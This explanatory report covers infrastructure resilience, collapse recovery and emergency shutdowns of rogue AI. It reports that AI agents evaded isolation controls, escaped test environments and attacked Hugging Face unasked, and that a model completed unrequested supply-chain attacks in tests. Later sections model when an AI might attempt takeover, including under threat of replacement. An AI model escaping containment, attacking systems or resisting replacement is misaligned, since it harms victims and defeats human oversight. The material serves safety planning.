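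The core of the internet held up better during the national blackout than people's connections to it. Traffic to core infrastructure fell by up to 70% but never stopped, according to a study described in the Internet Society's *When the lights went out*. This made little difference to most people, since someone without a phone signal can't reach a working data centre. Shortly after the blackout, a power failure inside a single large data centre disrupted global routing more than the blackout had.

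During the 2025 blackout, many people turned to battery-powered radios. WorldDAB's *Radio, key to the 2025 blackout* (2025) argues that broadcasting is critical infrastructure for this reason. WorldDAB represents the radio industry and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. One transmitter with a generator can reach a whole city, and listeners need only a cheap receiver and a few batteries.

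### Radio, satellites and stored information

If an outage lasted weeks, local broadcasts would not be enough, because governments would need to find out which regions had food and fuel, and cities would need to ask for help. The table compares the main options, using rough figures for common equipment.

| Method | Range | Power needed by the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM broadcast | Tens of kilometres | A few small batteries | Listeners cannot reply |
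| Hand-held two-way radio | A few kilometres, more from a hilltop | A few watts | Short range |
| Amateur shortwave station | Hundreds to thousands of kilometres | About 250 watts to send, 15 to listen | Needs a skilled operator |
| Satellite phone | Almost worldwide | A few watts | Depends on the company's computers and ground stations |
| Satellite internet dish | Almost worldwide | Roughly 25 to 100 watts | As for satellite phones |

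Shortwave radio works over long distances because a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere bends the signal back towards the ground. Two stations can exchange messages across an ocean without relying on any powered equipment or software between them, which is valuable after a cyberattack. However, reception changes with the time of day and the sun's activity, and the channel is slow. At 50 words a minute, a typical speed for a simple text mode, a 500-word sheet of instructions takes ten minutes to send.

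The power needs are modest. Suppose an operator has a 12-volt battery that stores 1,200 watt-hours, transmits for ten minutes of every hour and listens for the rest. The station uses about 54 watts on average, so the battery lasts around 22 hours. If the operator only listens, it lasts more than three days. One solar panel that supplies 500 watt-hours a day would run the station on the original schedule for about nine hours a day, for as long as the equipment works.

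Many people already own such stations. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that the world has three million amateur operators, perhaps half of whom use shortwave. Nobody knows how many have backup power or would be willing to leave their families to run a station, so Denkenberger and colleagues ignored amateurs when they worked out the cost of a dedicated network.

Their network would have ten two-way stations that could transmit across oceans and 4,000 receivers that could print incoming messages, all with backup power. They estimate that it would cost $5 million. According to an unpublished analysis they cite, 80% of humanity would live within about 40 kilometres of a receiver, or a day's travel without a motor vehicle. The first broadcasts would tell people that a plan existed, then explain how to find safe water, food and shelter. People in most places could not reply until they had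 found or repaired more transmitters.

Such a network would cost very little compared with hardening the grid, but each receiver would serve about 1.6 million people if the network reached 80% of the world's population. Most of the work would be copying messages from the printer and carrying them to that many people, and the $5 million may not cover it. The equipment could last for decades with regular tests, but its operators would change jobs much sooner and would need to train their successors.

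Satellite links are easier to use than shortwave and carry far more information. The satellites run on solar power, so a blackout does not affect them, but most satellite services pass calls through ground stations and check accounts on a company's computers. An attacker could target those systems, or their backup generators could run out of diesel. A government that relied on satellite phones would be wise to ask its supplier what would still work after a month without the grid.

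Stored information reduces the need to communicate during an outage. A waterworks can keep printed instructions for running its pumps by hand, and a local council can keep maps of wells, fuel depots and grain stores. A laptop or memory card can hold a medical library and an encyclopedia at almost no cost. Paper is bulkier but needs no charging, and nobody can alter it remotely. The material has to be up to date and in the right place before the outage begins.

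### Recognising a genuine message

Working radios are of limited use if people cannot tell who is speaking. AI systems can already imitate voices convincingly, and a few minutes of a mayor's recorded speeches may be enough to copy the mayor's voice. An attacker could use a fake voice to announce that polluted water was safe, send a food convoy to the wrong city or tell repair crews to stop work. Even a few exposed fakes could lead people to ignore real instructions.

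Before AI, impersonating an official usually required a person who could mimic the voice and knew the local details. An AI system might imitate hundreds of officials at once, in many languages, and answer questions in character. A familiar voice or a confident manner would then no longer be good evidence that a message was real.

The simplest protection is a list of codes on paper. Before any crisis, a government prints numbered six-digit codes and gives sealed copies to its broadcasters and local offices. Each official message ends with the next code on the list. A stranger has a one in a million chance of guessing it. Once a code has been broadcast, everyone knows it, so it must not be accepted again. The code is also not tied to the message's content, so an attacker who blocked a real broadcast but learned its code could attach that code to a false message.

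A digital signature solves that problem. The sender signs each message with a secret key, and every receiver checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to create signatures. The signature depends on the exact text, so changing even one word makes the check fail. Each message also needs a date and a number, or an attacker could record a genuine order and resend it days later. A common kind of signature is about 90 characters long, which would add around 20 seconds to a slow shortwave message. Noise that corrupts a single letter also causes a failure, so operators would have to repeat messages or use a mode that corrects errors.

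A network with only ten main transmitters would suit this method, since receivers would need to store only a few public keys. The secret keys should stay on devices that never connect to the internet, because an intruder in government networks might otherwise steal them before the blackout. Governments could also require signatures from two officials in different places, so that stealing one key or threatening one official would not be enough to forge a message.

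All of this has to happen while ordinary communications still work. After the attack, the public could not safely accept a new key over the radio, because an impostor could also send one. People who know each other can check identity by asking questions only the other could answer, but that does not work for a national broadcast.

Strict checking also has a drawback. In the first hours, much of the most useful advice would come from local police, doctors and engineers who had no signing keys. People who had learned to distrust every unsigned message might ignore a true warning about a gas leak. It seems sensible to reserve signatures for orders with large consequences, such as moving a city's population or shutting down a water system, and let people judge everyday advice for themselves.

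### What AI systems can do in cyberspace

ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* notes that cyberattacks so far have been small compared with the catastrophes in these studies, but warns that more powerful AI could let hackers massively disrupt critical infrastructure. Recent tests give some reason to take the warning seriously.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety framework. OpenAI had first treated a new model as "High", the level below, only seven months earlier. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI has limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

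The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulation before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust. Nobody had asked for the attack and the targets were outside the model's assignment, The Next Web reported in September 2026. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%.

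AI agents have also broken into real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The incident showed that many agents could attack a real target together without anyone telling them to.

These results fall far short of showing that an attacker could black out a continent. A test network is usually much smaller and more uniform than a grid, and may not have defenders who notice an intruder and respond. Real grids belong to many companies, with equipment of different ages and makes, so a method that works against one company may fail against its neighbour. Operators can disconnect a damaged region, switch to manual control and restart. To cause famine, an attacker would have to disable many grids at about the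 same time and keep them off for months, probably by damaging equipment or attacking again after each repair.

AI weakens some of these obstacles more than others. Many copies of a system could study many companies in parallel, so differences in equipment would offer less protection. They could also keep attacking during repairs without getting tired. But hacking can't damage a machine whose safety controls are purely mechanical, and defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses first. No public test measures the whole chain from a break-in to a lasting regional blackout. The results make a serious attack on a utility more plausible than it was a year ago, but they are not an estimate of the chance of global infrastructure loss.

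### How much the preparations would cover

These preparations work best for a temporary outage. If a cyberattack caused an outage in one country for a few days or weeks, batteries at mobile phone sites, fuel at waterworks, food at home and practice at restarting the grid would prevent much of the harm. All of these already exist somewhere, and neighbouring countries could send engineers, transformers and grain. The preparations would be just as useful in a storm or an accidental blackout, or if a government had to shut down infrastructure.

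An outage of several months is harder to manage. Blouin and colleagues' model suggests that a country like the United States could have enough food, so survival would depend on fuel rationing, working water systems and trusted communications. Radio networks and signed messages are cheap enough to set up for such an outage. Water is the weakest point, because people can live for weeks on little food but only days without drinking. A plan that relied on wood gas would still need diesel, solar power and hand pumps for most of the first seven months.

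Research on surviving a global loss of industry for more than a year consists of calculations and a few prototypes. The calculations suggest that the land could feed everyone, though with little margin, if enough people moved to where the food was or found ways to transport it. Nobody has tried to run a modern country under those conditions. Some regions would probably keep farming and governing themselves even if others starved, so the loss of industry alone seems unlikely to cause human extinction, but billions could still die.

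These estimates assume that the attack ends. An AI system or a government that kept attacking could disable each power station as it came back online, jam the radio and track fuel convoys. Manual controls, local food and paper records would hold up better than anything connected to a network, and would give people more time to find the attacker and cut off its access.

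## Planning for recovery after a collapse

If electricity, trade and government all failed for long enough, emergency supplies would run out and survivors would have to rebuild the systems that had produced them. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* defines a civilisational collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems at once, for more than six months. A blackout across one continent would not meet this definition, which covers systems such as industrial farming, power, transport and effective government.

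### What has to come first

Public order comes first, because few people will plant a field if they expect someone else to take the crop. According to Hanson, order can fail faster than the physical damage would suggest, because people cooperate partly to protect their reputations, and next year's reputation matters less to someone who may not survive this year. A judge who would usually refuse a bribe may accept it. Others then steal because they expect to get away with it, and still others stop investing in anything a thief could take. In Hanson's speculative curve for extreme disasters, only one in fifty people who survived the event itself also survived the social collapse.

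Rodriguez expects goods left in shops and warehouses to support survivors for one to ten years. She calls this the grace period, a term from *The Knowledge*, astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell's 2014 handbook for rebuilding civilisation. During those years people would have to learn to farm well enough to produce a surplus, so that some of them could make tools instead of growing food. With crop rotation, fertiliser and simple machinery, one farmer could feed about five other people, roughly what British farmers achieved after their agricultural revolution.

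Energy and tools develop together. Wood and charcoal provide heat, while animals and water wheels provide mechanical power. A crude wood-fired kiln makes bricks for a better kiln, and a hotter fire lets people melt scrap metal and cast it into parts. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

Industry comes last because it needs a large population. A tractor is useful only if other people make fuel, tyres and bearings, and those people need suppliers too. Hanson concluded that a very small group could not keep modern machines running for long, and that its books would describe things nobody could use. The group would have to start again with hunting and gathering, so he wanted refuges to include foragers and subsistence farmers. He suggested rotating them in from a protected region where they could keep practising their skills. He also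 suggested testing the idea by isolating people near a refuge for long periods.

The supplies worth storing depend on how many people survive. For example, a hundred survivors need fish hooks and someone who can use them, while ten million could make good use of a chemistry textbook.

### Instructions, seeds and tools

*The Knowledge* concentrates on techniques that make others possible. People can make lime by roasting limestone or seashells, then use it to make mortar, treat sewage and improve soil. Wood ash supplies the alkali for soap. A mixture of sugar, salt and clean water in the right proportions can keep someone with severe diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Early societies had the ingredients for much of this but did not know about germs, so a few pages of medical advice could prevent many deaths.

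Such instructions are most useful where people will look for them, so it makes sense to keep paper copies in many towns. By contrast, the Arch Mission Foundation's archive on the Moon, which came up in the discussion of *Irrecoverable collapse*, is safe from looters, but survivors could not read it until they had rebuilt rockets.

Seed stores can be small because crops multiply. Wheat farmers sow very roughly 150 kilograms of seed per hectare. At a pre-industrial yield of 1.3 tonnes per hectare, each harvest returns almost nine times the seed sown. One tonne could therefore become about 650 tonnes after three harvests, enough to sow more than 4,000 hectares, but the growers would need other food while they replanted the grain. Many modern maize and vegetable varieties are hybrids, and seeds saved from them do not reliably grow into the same kind of plant, so a store should hold older varieties.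 Someone also has to keep the seeds cold and dry and replace them before they die.

Hand tools, hand pumps and ploughs are bulky but last for decades. Volunteers could test a store of supplies by trying to grow food and make tools using only its contents. If most volunteers failed, the store's designers would learn what was missing.

Archives help recovery, but less than state-led efforts do, according to a summary of Ladish's *Update on civilizational collapse research* (2020). Survivors with a manual for building a water wheel would still need a way to settle who owns the river.

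### Who takes charge, and where

Continuity of government means arranging in advance for someone with recognised authority to remain in charge. National plans usually include a line of succession, a protected place to work and copies of essential records. Hanson recommended settling property rights beforehand as well. Companies that could count on keeping their goods in a crisis would have a reason to store what people would need, and governments could subsidise stores that benefited everyone. But people often resent those who profit from shortages, so a promise to respect property might not be kept once food ran short. Police can also promise to keep order after a collapse, but such events are too rare for anyone to check whether the police keep that promise.

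After months without communications, most people would deal with a town council or a local commander, regardless of the national plan. Preserving a cabinet in a bunker would achieve little if no district could settle land disputes. Local governments could prepare their own lines of succession, paper land registers and rationing rules. Emergency powers should have an end date, since a leader who restores order may not want to give them up.

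The regions likely to recover first grow more food than they eat, produce their own energy, have metal and workshops nearby, and lie far from the worst damage. Boyd and Wilson's island rankings use several of these criteria, but the best places depend on the cause of the collapse. Moersdorf and colleagues expect a loss of industry to reduce harvests less in Africa than in Central Europe, which has more factories and engineers. Food production and manufacturing might therefore recover first on different continents, and each would be less useful until ships could connect them.

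### Would enough people survive to rebuild?

Rodriguez considered catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of humanity, and thought extinction within about a generation unlikely in all three. Even in the last case, 800,000 people would remain. Her main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups, so a drought or an epidemic that wiped out one would miss others. If each of N groups has a chance q of dying out, and their fates are independent, then

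chance that all groups die out = q^N

Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, that rises to 45%, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group that large would almost certainly die out.

The calculation is very sensitive to the assumption that each group survives or dies out independently of the others. If there were a 5% chance of a single shock that killed every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledged that correlation would make her figures too low. She also worried that groups might avoid each other for fear of infection and become too small to sustain themselves.

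Although the explorers on the Franklin expedition were trained and well supplied, they died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills that the Inuit used to live there. Most city dwellers would similarly lack the skills to survive a collapse. But Rodriguez estimates that the world has one to two billion subsistence farmers, and many of them could continue farming without industry. A small group of survivors could also be enough to rebuild a population. About ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of some genetic diseases.

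Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She called the work a first step and spent only five to ten hours on the section about living without food, water and power systems.

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports in *Civilisation resilience* that Rodriguez put the chance of eventual recovery at about 90–97% after a nuclear winter that killed 90–99.99% of people. It adds that all of this could be mistaken because so little research exists.

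### The way back to industry

*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) adds up typical times for three stages to estimate how long it would take to get from hunting and gathering to a modern economy.

| Stage | Typical time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to early farming | 2,000 years | Radiocarbon dates and early farming in the Near East |
| Early farming to a pre-industrial state | 2,500 years | 23 regional histories of growing social complexity |
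| Pre-industrial state to modern industry | 500 years | The share of workers employed in farming |

Jehn's three stages take about 5,000 years in total, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, which is well below the limit of 20,000 years Hanson suggested. But Jehn assumed that the climate would be favourable and that each stage would succeed, and he took the stages from different societies because no single society went through all three in this way.

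On these figures, survivors who kept both agriculture and an organised state would avoid 4,500 of the 5,000 years. That supports Dartnell's advice, in the 2025 interview compilation *Rebuilding after apocalypse*, to soften the collapse so that society does not regress too far. China offers some hope for the last stage, because it cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in fifty years by using technology that other countries already had. Jehn expected survivors to lack this help, but good records and working machines might provide some of it.

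It is harder to judge whether industry would return at all. Jebari has argued that industrialisation may be much less likely to happen again because the Industrial Revolution began only once, in Britain, whereas farming began independently in several places. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* offers the reply, which it treats as very speculative, that industry spread too quickly for other societies to develop it on their own. Both arguments rest on a single event, and survivors who knew that engines were possible would have an advantage that eighteenth-century Britain lacked.

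Survivors would also have less coal within easy reach. Britain's first steam engines burned a lot of it, and later societies have used up many of the best deposits. One of Jehn's readers argued that without such cheap energy, industry might never return. Another replied that some coal is still easy to reach. Metals are less of a problem, because mining does not destroy them. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that they would still be available above ground a thousand years after a collapse. Survivors could melt down cars and bridges, but would need fuel to do it. Hydropower and charcoal could replace some coal, perhaps enough for slow industrialisation in regions with rivers and forests.

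### The society that returns

In a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), Haydn Belfield thinks a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or a permanent failure to recover, though he does not rule out either. He thinks the ethical and political systems that would dominate the recovered world matter more, since they could be much worse for humanity's future than today's.

A recovery could restore technology and still produce such a world. People might accept a harsh ruler who kept the roads safe, and that ruler's successors might control the first factories. Surviving universities, courts and religious organisations could limit this power or support it. Decline is not certain, since disasters have also led people to cooperate and reform. But today's liberal institutions took centuries to develop and might not return when industry does.

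One participant in the discussion of *Irrecoverable collapse* feared that a collapse could lead to global totalitarianism or put worse values into later AI systems. Another replied that a global totalitarian government would need advanced technology, so humanity would already have recovered a long way. That is reasonable, but it means the political danger would arise at about the same stage as advanced AI returned, when bad values could do the most lasting damage.

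### Facing AI a second time

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilisation can cause its own collapse. A civilisation that recovers in this sense can again build dangerous AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, so the benefit of recovery depends on what happens next.

Let s₁ be the chance that today's civilisation gets through this period safely, c the chance that it collapses but leaves survivors, R the chance that they recover, and s₂ the chance that the second civilisation gets through. If there are only two attempts,

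chance of lasting success = s₁ + c × R × s₂

Suppose s₁ is 70% and c is 10%, leaving 20% for extinction, takeover and other permanent failures on the first attempt. The table shows the effect of changing s₂ when R is 80%.

| Chance the second attempt succeeds | Chance of lasting success | Gain from raising R to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77.2% | 0.90 points |
| 70% | 75.6% | 0.70 points |
| 35% | 72.8% | 0.35 points |
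| 10% | 70.8% | 0.10 points |

The same seed stores and manuals are worth nine times as much in the first row as in the last. Improving the second attempt may also be better than making recovery more likely. With s₂ at 70%, raising it by ten percentage points adds 0.8 points, slightly more than the 0.7 from raising R by the same amount. A gain in s₂ is worth more than an equal gain in R whenever R is larger than s₂. If Rodriguez's estimate of 90–97% is right, R can rise by at most three to ten points.

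In this example, a collapse lowers civilisation's chance of success from 78% to 56%. Someone who expects AI to go badly might still see a collapse as a chance to start again, but the second attempt would need a 97% chance of success just to make up the difference, and billions of people might have died.

Civilisation could also collapse more than twice. Researchers can model this with a Markov chain, which gives each state of civilisation a fixed chance of leading to each other state. A contributor to the discussion of *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* has written a calculator that does this. If every attempt had the odds in the example, unlimited attempts would raise the chance of success only from 75.6% to 76.1%. Later attempts might have worse odds because each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to obtain. In a comment on *Fruit picking as an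 existential risk*, its author said that such losses are extremely hard to model sensibly and that an earlier model was too simple to do so.

A rebuilt civilization might be safer if people remembered why the first one collapsed. A store of knowledge for survivors could include an honest history of the disaster, research on AI safety and examples of laws that worked, along with farming manuals, though people may stop heeding its warnings after thousands of years. Instructions for basic tasks such as making soap would help almost everyone, but detailed designs for AI systems could bring the danger back before anyone had rebuilt the institutions to control it. Slower growth during recovery would give governments more time to react to each new technology. But it would also lengthen the period when people could build nuclear weapons or pathogens without being able to defend against them, and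 scarce energy could add to conflict.

### When AI caused the collapse

Rodriguez's cases involve pandemics, nuclear winter and biological weapons. Survivors of those disasters could restart a computer without worrying that the computer had caused the disaster. The same would mostly be true after an AI-assisted pandemic. But after an autonomous cyberattack, copies of the attacking system might remain on disks and in backups, and restoring power to a data centre could restart that system. Engineers would need to keep machines disconnected until they had erased or replaced the software. If a hostile AI were still active, it could interfere with the whole recovery.

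The length of the collapse would determine how much of today's AI survived. After five years, many chips would probably still work and some disks would still hold trained models. A group with a data centre and a hydroelectric dam might run advanced AI long before anyone could manufacture a new chip, and perhaps before the region had a functioning court. The second encounter with AI could then come near the start of recovery, a possibility the two-attempt calculation does not account for. Securing or destroying dangerous models might be one of a new government's first jobs. After several centuries, the disks would be unreadable and the chips mostly useless, so people would have to rebuild the chip industry before they could run advanced AI again.

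AI systems that survive the collapse could also help. A small model on a solar-powered laptop could translate manuals, diagnose common illnesses and answer questions that no local expert could. But a recovery plan that relies on a model in a distant data centre would fail as soon as the network did. Even the laptop would eventually break, and survivors might reasonably distrust a system related to the one that caused the disaster. If no doctor was left, they would also find it hard to tell whether the model had given the wrong dose of a medicine. Planners can find some of these weaknesses by running a recovery exercise with every AI tool switched off.

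Such an exercise would not restore skills that people had already lost. The optimistic estimates depend on survivors remembering how things work. If AI had taken over engineering, medicine and farm management years before the collapse, fewer people would have that knowledge, even if the buildings and machines were intact. Subsistence farmers and people who still practised a trade by hand would be less affected. Paying some people to keep operating water systems, repairing engines and growing food without AI would preserve skills that a manual cannot fully teach.

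## Withstanding an emergency shutdown of AI systems

If an AI system escaped human control, people might have to switch off the data centres it ran on, the networks it used or even the electricity supply. A long blackout could leave millions without food or water, so leaders might hesitate until it was too late. Food reserves, backup power and radios would make a shutdown less deadly and so easier to order. This is the main argument that resilience measures help even when the danger is the AI itself.

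In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) builds a conceptual framework around this argument. The paper includes no experiments and no estimates of how many people a shutdown would harm.

### Three levels of shutdown

Gruetzemacher distinguishes loss of control that would be extremely costly to reverse from loss of control that would be impossible to reverse. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a plan for stopping the system and recovering afterwards. If it would be impossible, no such plan can help, so people have to act beforehand to ensure that control could still be regained, even at extreme cost. For example, they could build robots that stop working unless humans regularly renew a cryptographic authorisation, and power stations that staff can always shut down by hand.

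This part of the framework draws on *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, in which Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND argue that even a superintelligence would face the limits of computation and physics. A reply, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, points out that such safeguards would also stop a superintelligence that obeyed a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. Nobody has built them at the scale this would require, and Gruetzemacher is unsure which organisation could manage the work.

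He describes three classes of response for the extremely costly cases. The measures also depend on whether the system is hostile or control was lost by accident, for example because many AI systems interacted too fast for anyone to intervene.

| Class | Against a hostile system | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, at most one data centre offline | Automatic off switches and required human approval |
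| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down electricity and production | Several countries shutting down systems and disconnecting shared infrastructure |

Leaders facing a hostile AI system would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they were confident it had worked. For accidents, they would need circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge.

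In a Class 2 response, a government would deliberately cause something like an infrastructure-loss scenario. Gruetzemacher expects it could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care, and would reserve it for when humans are about to lose power over the future. He wants leaders to have extremely strong evidence before they order it, but doubts they could get such evidence quickly.

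He calls preparation for these side effects "resilience to containment measures". Food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. However, he says no state has acted on their findings. He also lists medicines, backup power and, in cold countries, winter gas supplies.

### How the Hugging Face incident ended

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not require an emergency shutdown of AI systems. The agents had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible.

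Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and revoked credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials after its own investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. That was how OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

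There is no sign that anyone had to shut down public networks or electricity. The response was Class 0 in Gruetzemacher's scheme, and it resembles a hypothetical case he had described two months earlier, in which people detect and terminate a rogue agent that is exploiting software flaws. The incident may not have been a loss of control by his strict definition, since regaining control took fairly little effort. It is encouraging about small break-ins, but ending it did not involve food or power reserves.

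### When shutting down makes sense

A leader facing a larger incident would have to compare two harms. Let p be the probability that the AI system will cause a disaster if nobody stops it, D the harm from that disaster, and S the harm from a shutdown. If a shutdown would certainly work, it makes sense when

p × D > S, or p > S ÷ D

Suppose the disaster would kill a billion people and the shutdown 100 million. The leader should order the shutdown once the probability of the disaster exceeds 10%. If reserves halve the deaths from a shutdown to 50 million, the threshold falls to 5%. The leader can then act on weaker evidence, which probably means acting earlier.

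A shutdown might also fail. If it has a 50% chance of stopping the disaster, the expected benefit halves and the threshold doubles. Reserves that would otherwise cut the threshold to 5% would then only bring it back to 10%.

Gruetzemacher proposes a similar rule without the probability. He would allow each class of response once the damage from the incident was roughly as large as the damage the response would cause. The probability matters because leaders would often have to decide before most of the damage had happened.

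Lower thresholds also lead to more needless shutdowns. Suppose a government receives ten separate warnings over several decades. One has a 30% chance of being correct, four have a 7% chance each, and five have a 1% chance each. The next table compares the results if the government follows the rule and shutdowns always work.

| All numbers invented | Without reserves | With reserves |
|---|---|---|
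| Deaths from each shutdown | 100 million | 50 million |
| Probability needed to act | 10% | 5% |
| Shutdowns | 1 | 5 |
| Needless shutdowns, on average | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Expected deaths from shutdowns | 100 million | 250 million |
| Expected deaths from disasters | 330 million | 50 million |
| Total expected deaths | 430 million | 300 million |

With the reserves, each shutdown is half as deadly, but there are five times as many, so shutdowns kill more people in total. The reserves are still worth having because they prevent more deaths from disasters than they add through shutdowns.

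This result depends on the government judging the warnings correctly. If the four warnings it rated at 7% had only a 1% chance each, total expected deaths would be 190 million without reserves and 300 million with them, because the reserves would have led the government to order four shutdowns expected to kill more people than they saved. If the government had kept the 10% threshold, the same reserves would have cut the total to 140 million. Governments that build reserves therefore also need good ways to check warnings, and perhaps a rule that stops leaders from ordering a shutdown just because the country can withstand one.

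The cost of a shutdown hardly affects the decision for someone who counts the loss of all future generations, because D becomes so large that even a tiny probability justifies acting. But a president who expects millions of citizens to die in a shutdown may still refuse to order it. For such leaders, the case for reserves depends on how people behave under pressure, which the formula cannot predict.

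### What officials wanted in RAND's exercises

Some evidence on that comes from four two-hour exercises that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran at RAND and described in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Participants played senior American officials advising the president after a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted infrastructure across the country. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

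Participants in all four exercises wanted to shut down machines and infrastructure that the agents might use. They doubted that the government could do this and did not know which systems to disconnect first. They were also unsure how their emergency measures would affect society and asked for better estimates, which supports Gruetzemacher's premise that leaders would worry about a shutdown's side effects.

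They asked for several things to exist before a crisis:

- plans for shutting down particular systems instead of everything at once
- backups for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care
- communications that a rogue AI could not easily compromise
- a private channel to the Chinese government

In the first part of the exercise, their advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. An attack by China might call for moving forces towards Taiwan, while a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. People would also need food and power reserves whoever caused the emergency.

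About 50 people took part in the exercises, including 17 current or former government officials. The exercises showed what participants thought they would lack, but not whether reserves would have changed their advice. RAND could test this by running the scenario with two sets of groups and telling only one set that the country had three months of food and backup power. Smith and colleagues suggest that future versions could include investments in protecting infrastructure.

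RAND has also made a case for resilience that does not depend on an AI takeover. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) thinks damaging AI incidents may become a lasting part of life, as accidents are in other complex technologies. A country that withstands them well could gain more from AI over time than the country that developed it first. If he is right, backup systems would be useful in many smaller incidents and would be easier for governments to fund.

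### Could the threat of a shutdown deter an AI system?

Gruetzemacher also claims that resilience could discourage a hostile system from attempting a takeover. Reserves make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, so the threat of a shutdown becomes more credible and the system would be less certain of success.

Suppose an AI system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0, and continued obedience at 40. It will attempt a takeover only if it expects more than a 40% chance of success. If resilience lowers its estimate from 60% to 30%, it will continue to obey.

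If developers were about to replace the system with a model that has different goals, obedience might be worth only 5, because the system would soon have no influence. Even a 30% chance of success would then be well worth taking. Gruetzemacher acknowledges elsewhere that systems facing replacement may take significant risks, but he does not apply this to his deterrence claim. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a similar case, in which an AI system flees because it considers designing its own successor too risky.

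The claim therefore assumes that the system has goals that a takeover would serve and a failed attempt would set back, and that it expects an acceptable future if it keeps obeying. Offering to preserve a model instead of deleting it might deter some systems more than a larger grain store would, though nobody knows whether this would work.

The claim also assumes that the system knows about the reserves, believes that leaders would use their power to shut it down, and can estimate its chances reasonably well. A system that wrongly expected to win would not be deterred. This becomes a serious problem when many AI systems are in use, because the ones that overestimate their chances are the most likely to try. If each of ten systems independently had a 90% chance of being deterred, the chance that all ten would hold back would be about 35%.

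The Hugging Face agents do not seem to have considered anything like a takeover. Fortune (2026) reported that they were trying to pass a hacking test, and an employee who helped investigate the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A threat to shut down the power grid would probably not have deterred them. Deterrence does little against a system that causes harm while pursuing a narrow task without considering how people will respond.

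Researchers could give AI systems simulated opportunities to seize power and vary how well people could survive a shutdown. The results would be hard to interpret, since models may behave differently when tested. Until there is better evidence, deterrence seems a poor reason to build reserves, though it may be an extra benefit.

### Late detection

Someone must notice a danger before a leader can order a shutdown in response. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for an emergency response. They warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Their recommendations include shared detection criteria, possible mandatory incident reporting, and regular exercises at AI companies.

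The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including deception, manipulation of people and a system secretly pursuing its own goals. Someone would still have to decide, for example, how much deception would justify switching off a data centre.

OpenAI's experience suggests that companies can overlook warnings they already have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour began more than two months before the attack on Hugging Face, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The independent review by METR and Redwood Research did not examine most of that period, as it covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI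 publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Reserves can help a little here, because a leader with enough of them to get through a shutdown does not have to wait for proof. But they do not make a late shutdown more effective. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework, although his argument depends on it.

### One country acting alone

An AI system that had spread abroad could keep running after one country switched off its own data centres. That country would suffer the full harm of the shutdown but might gain little protection.

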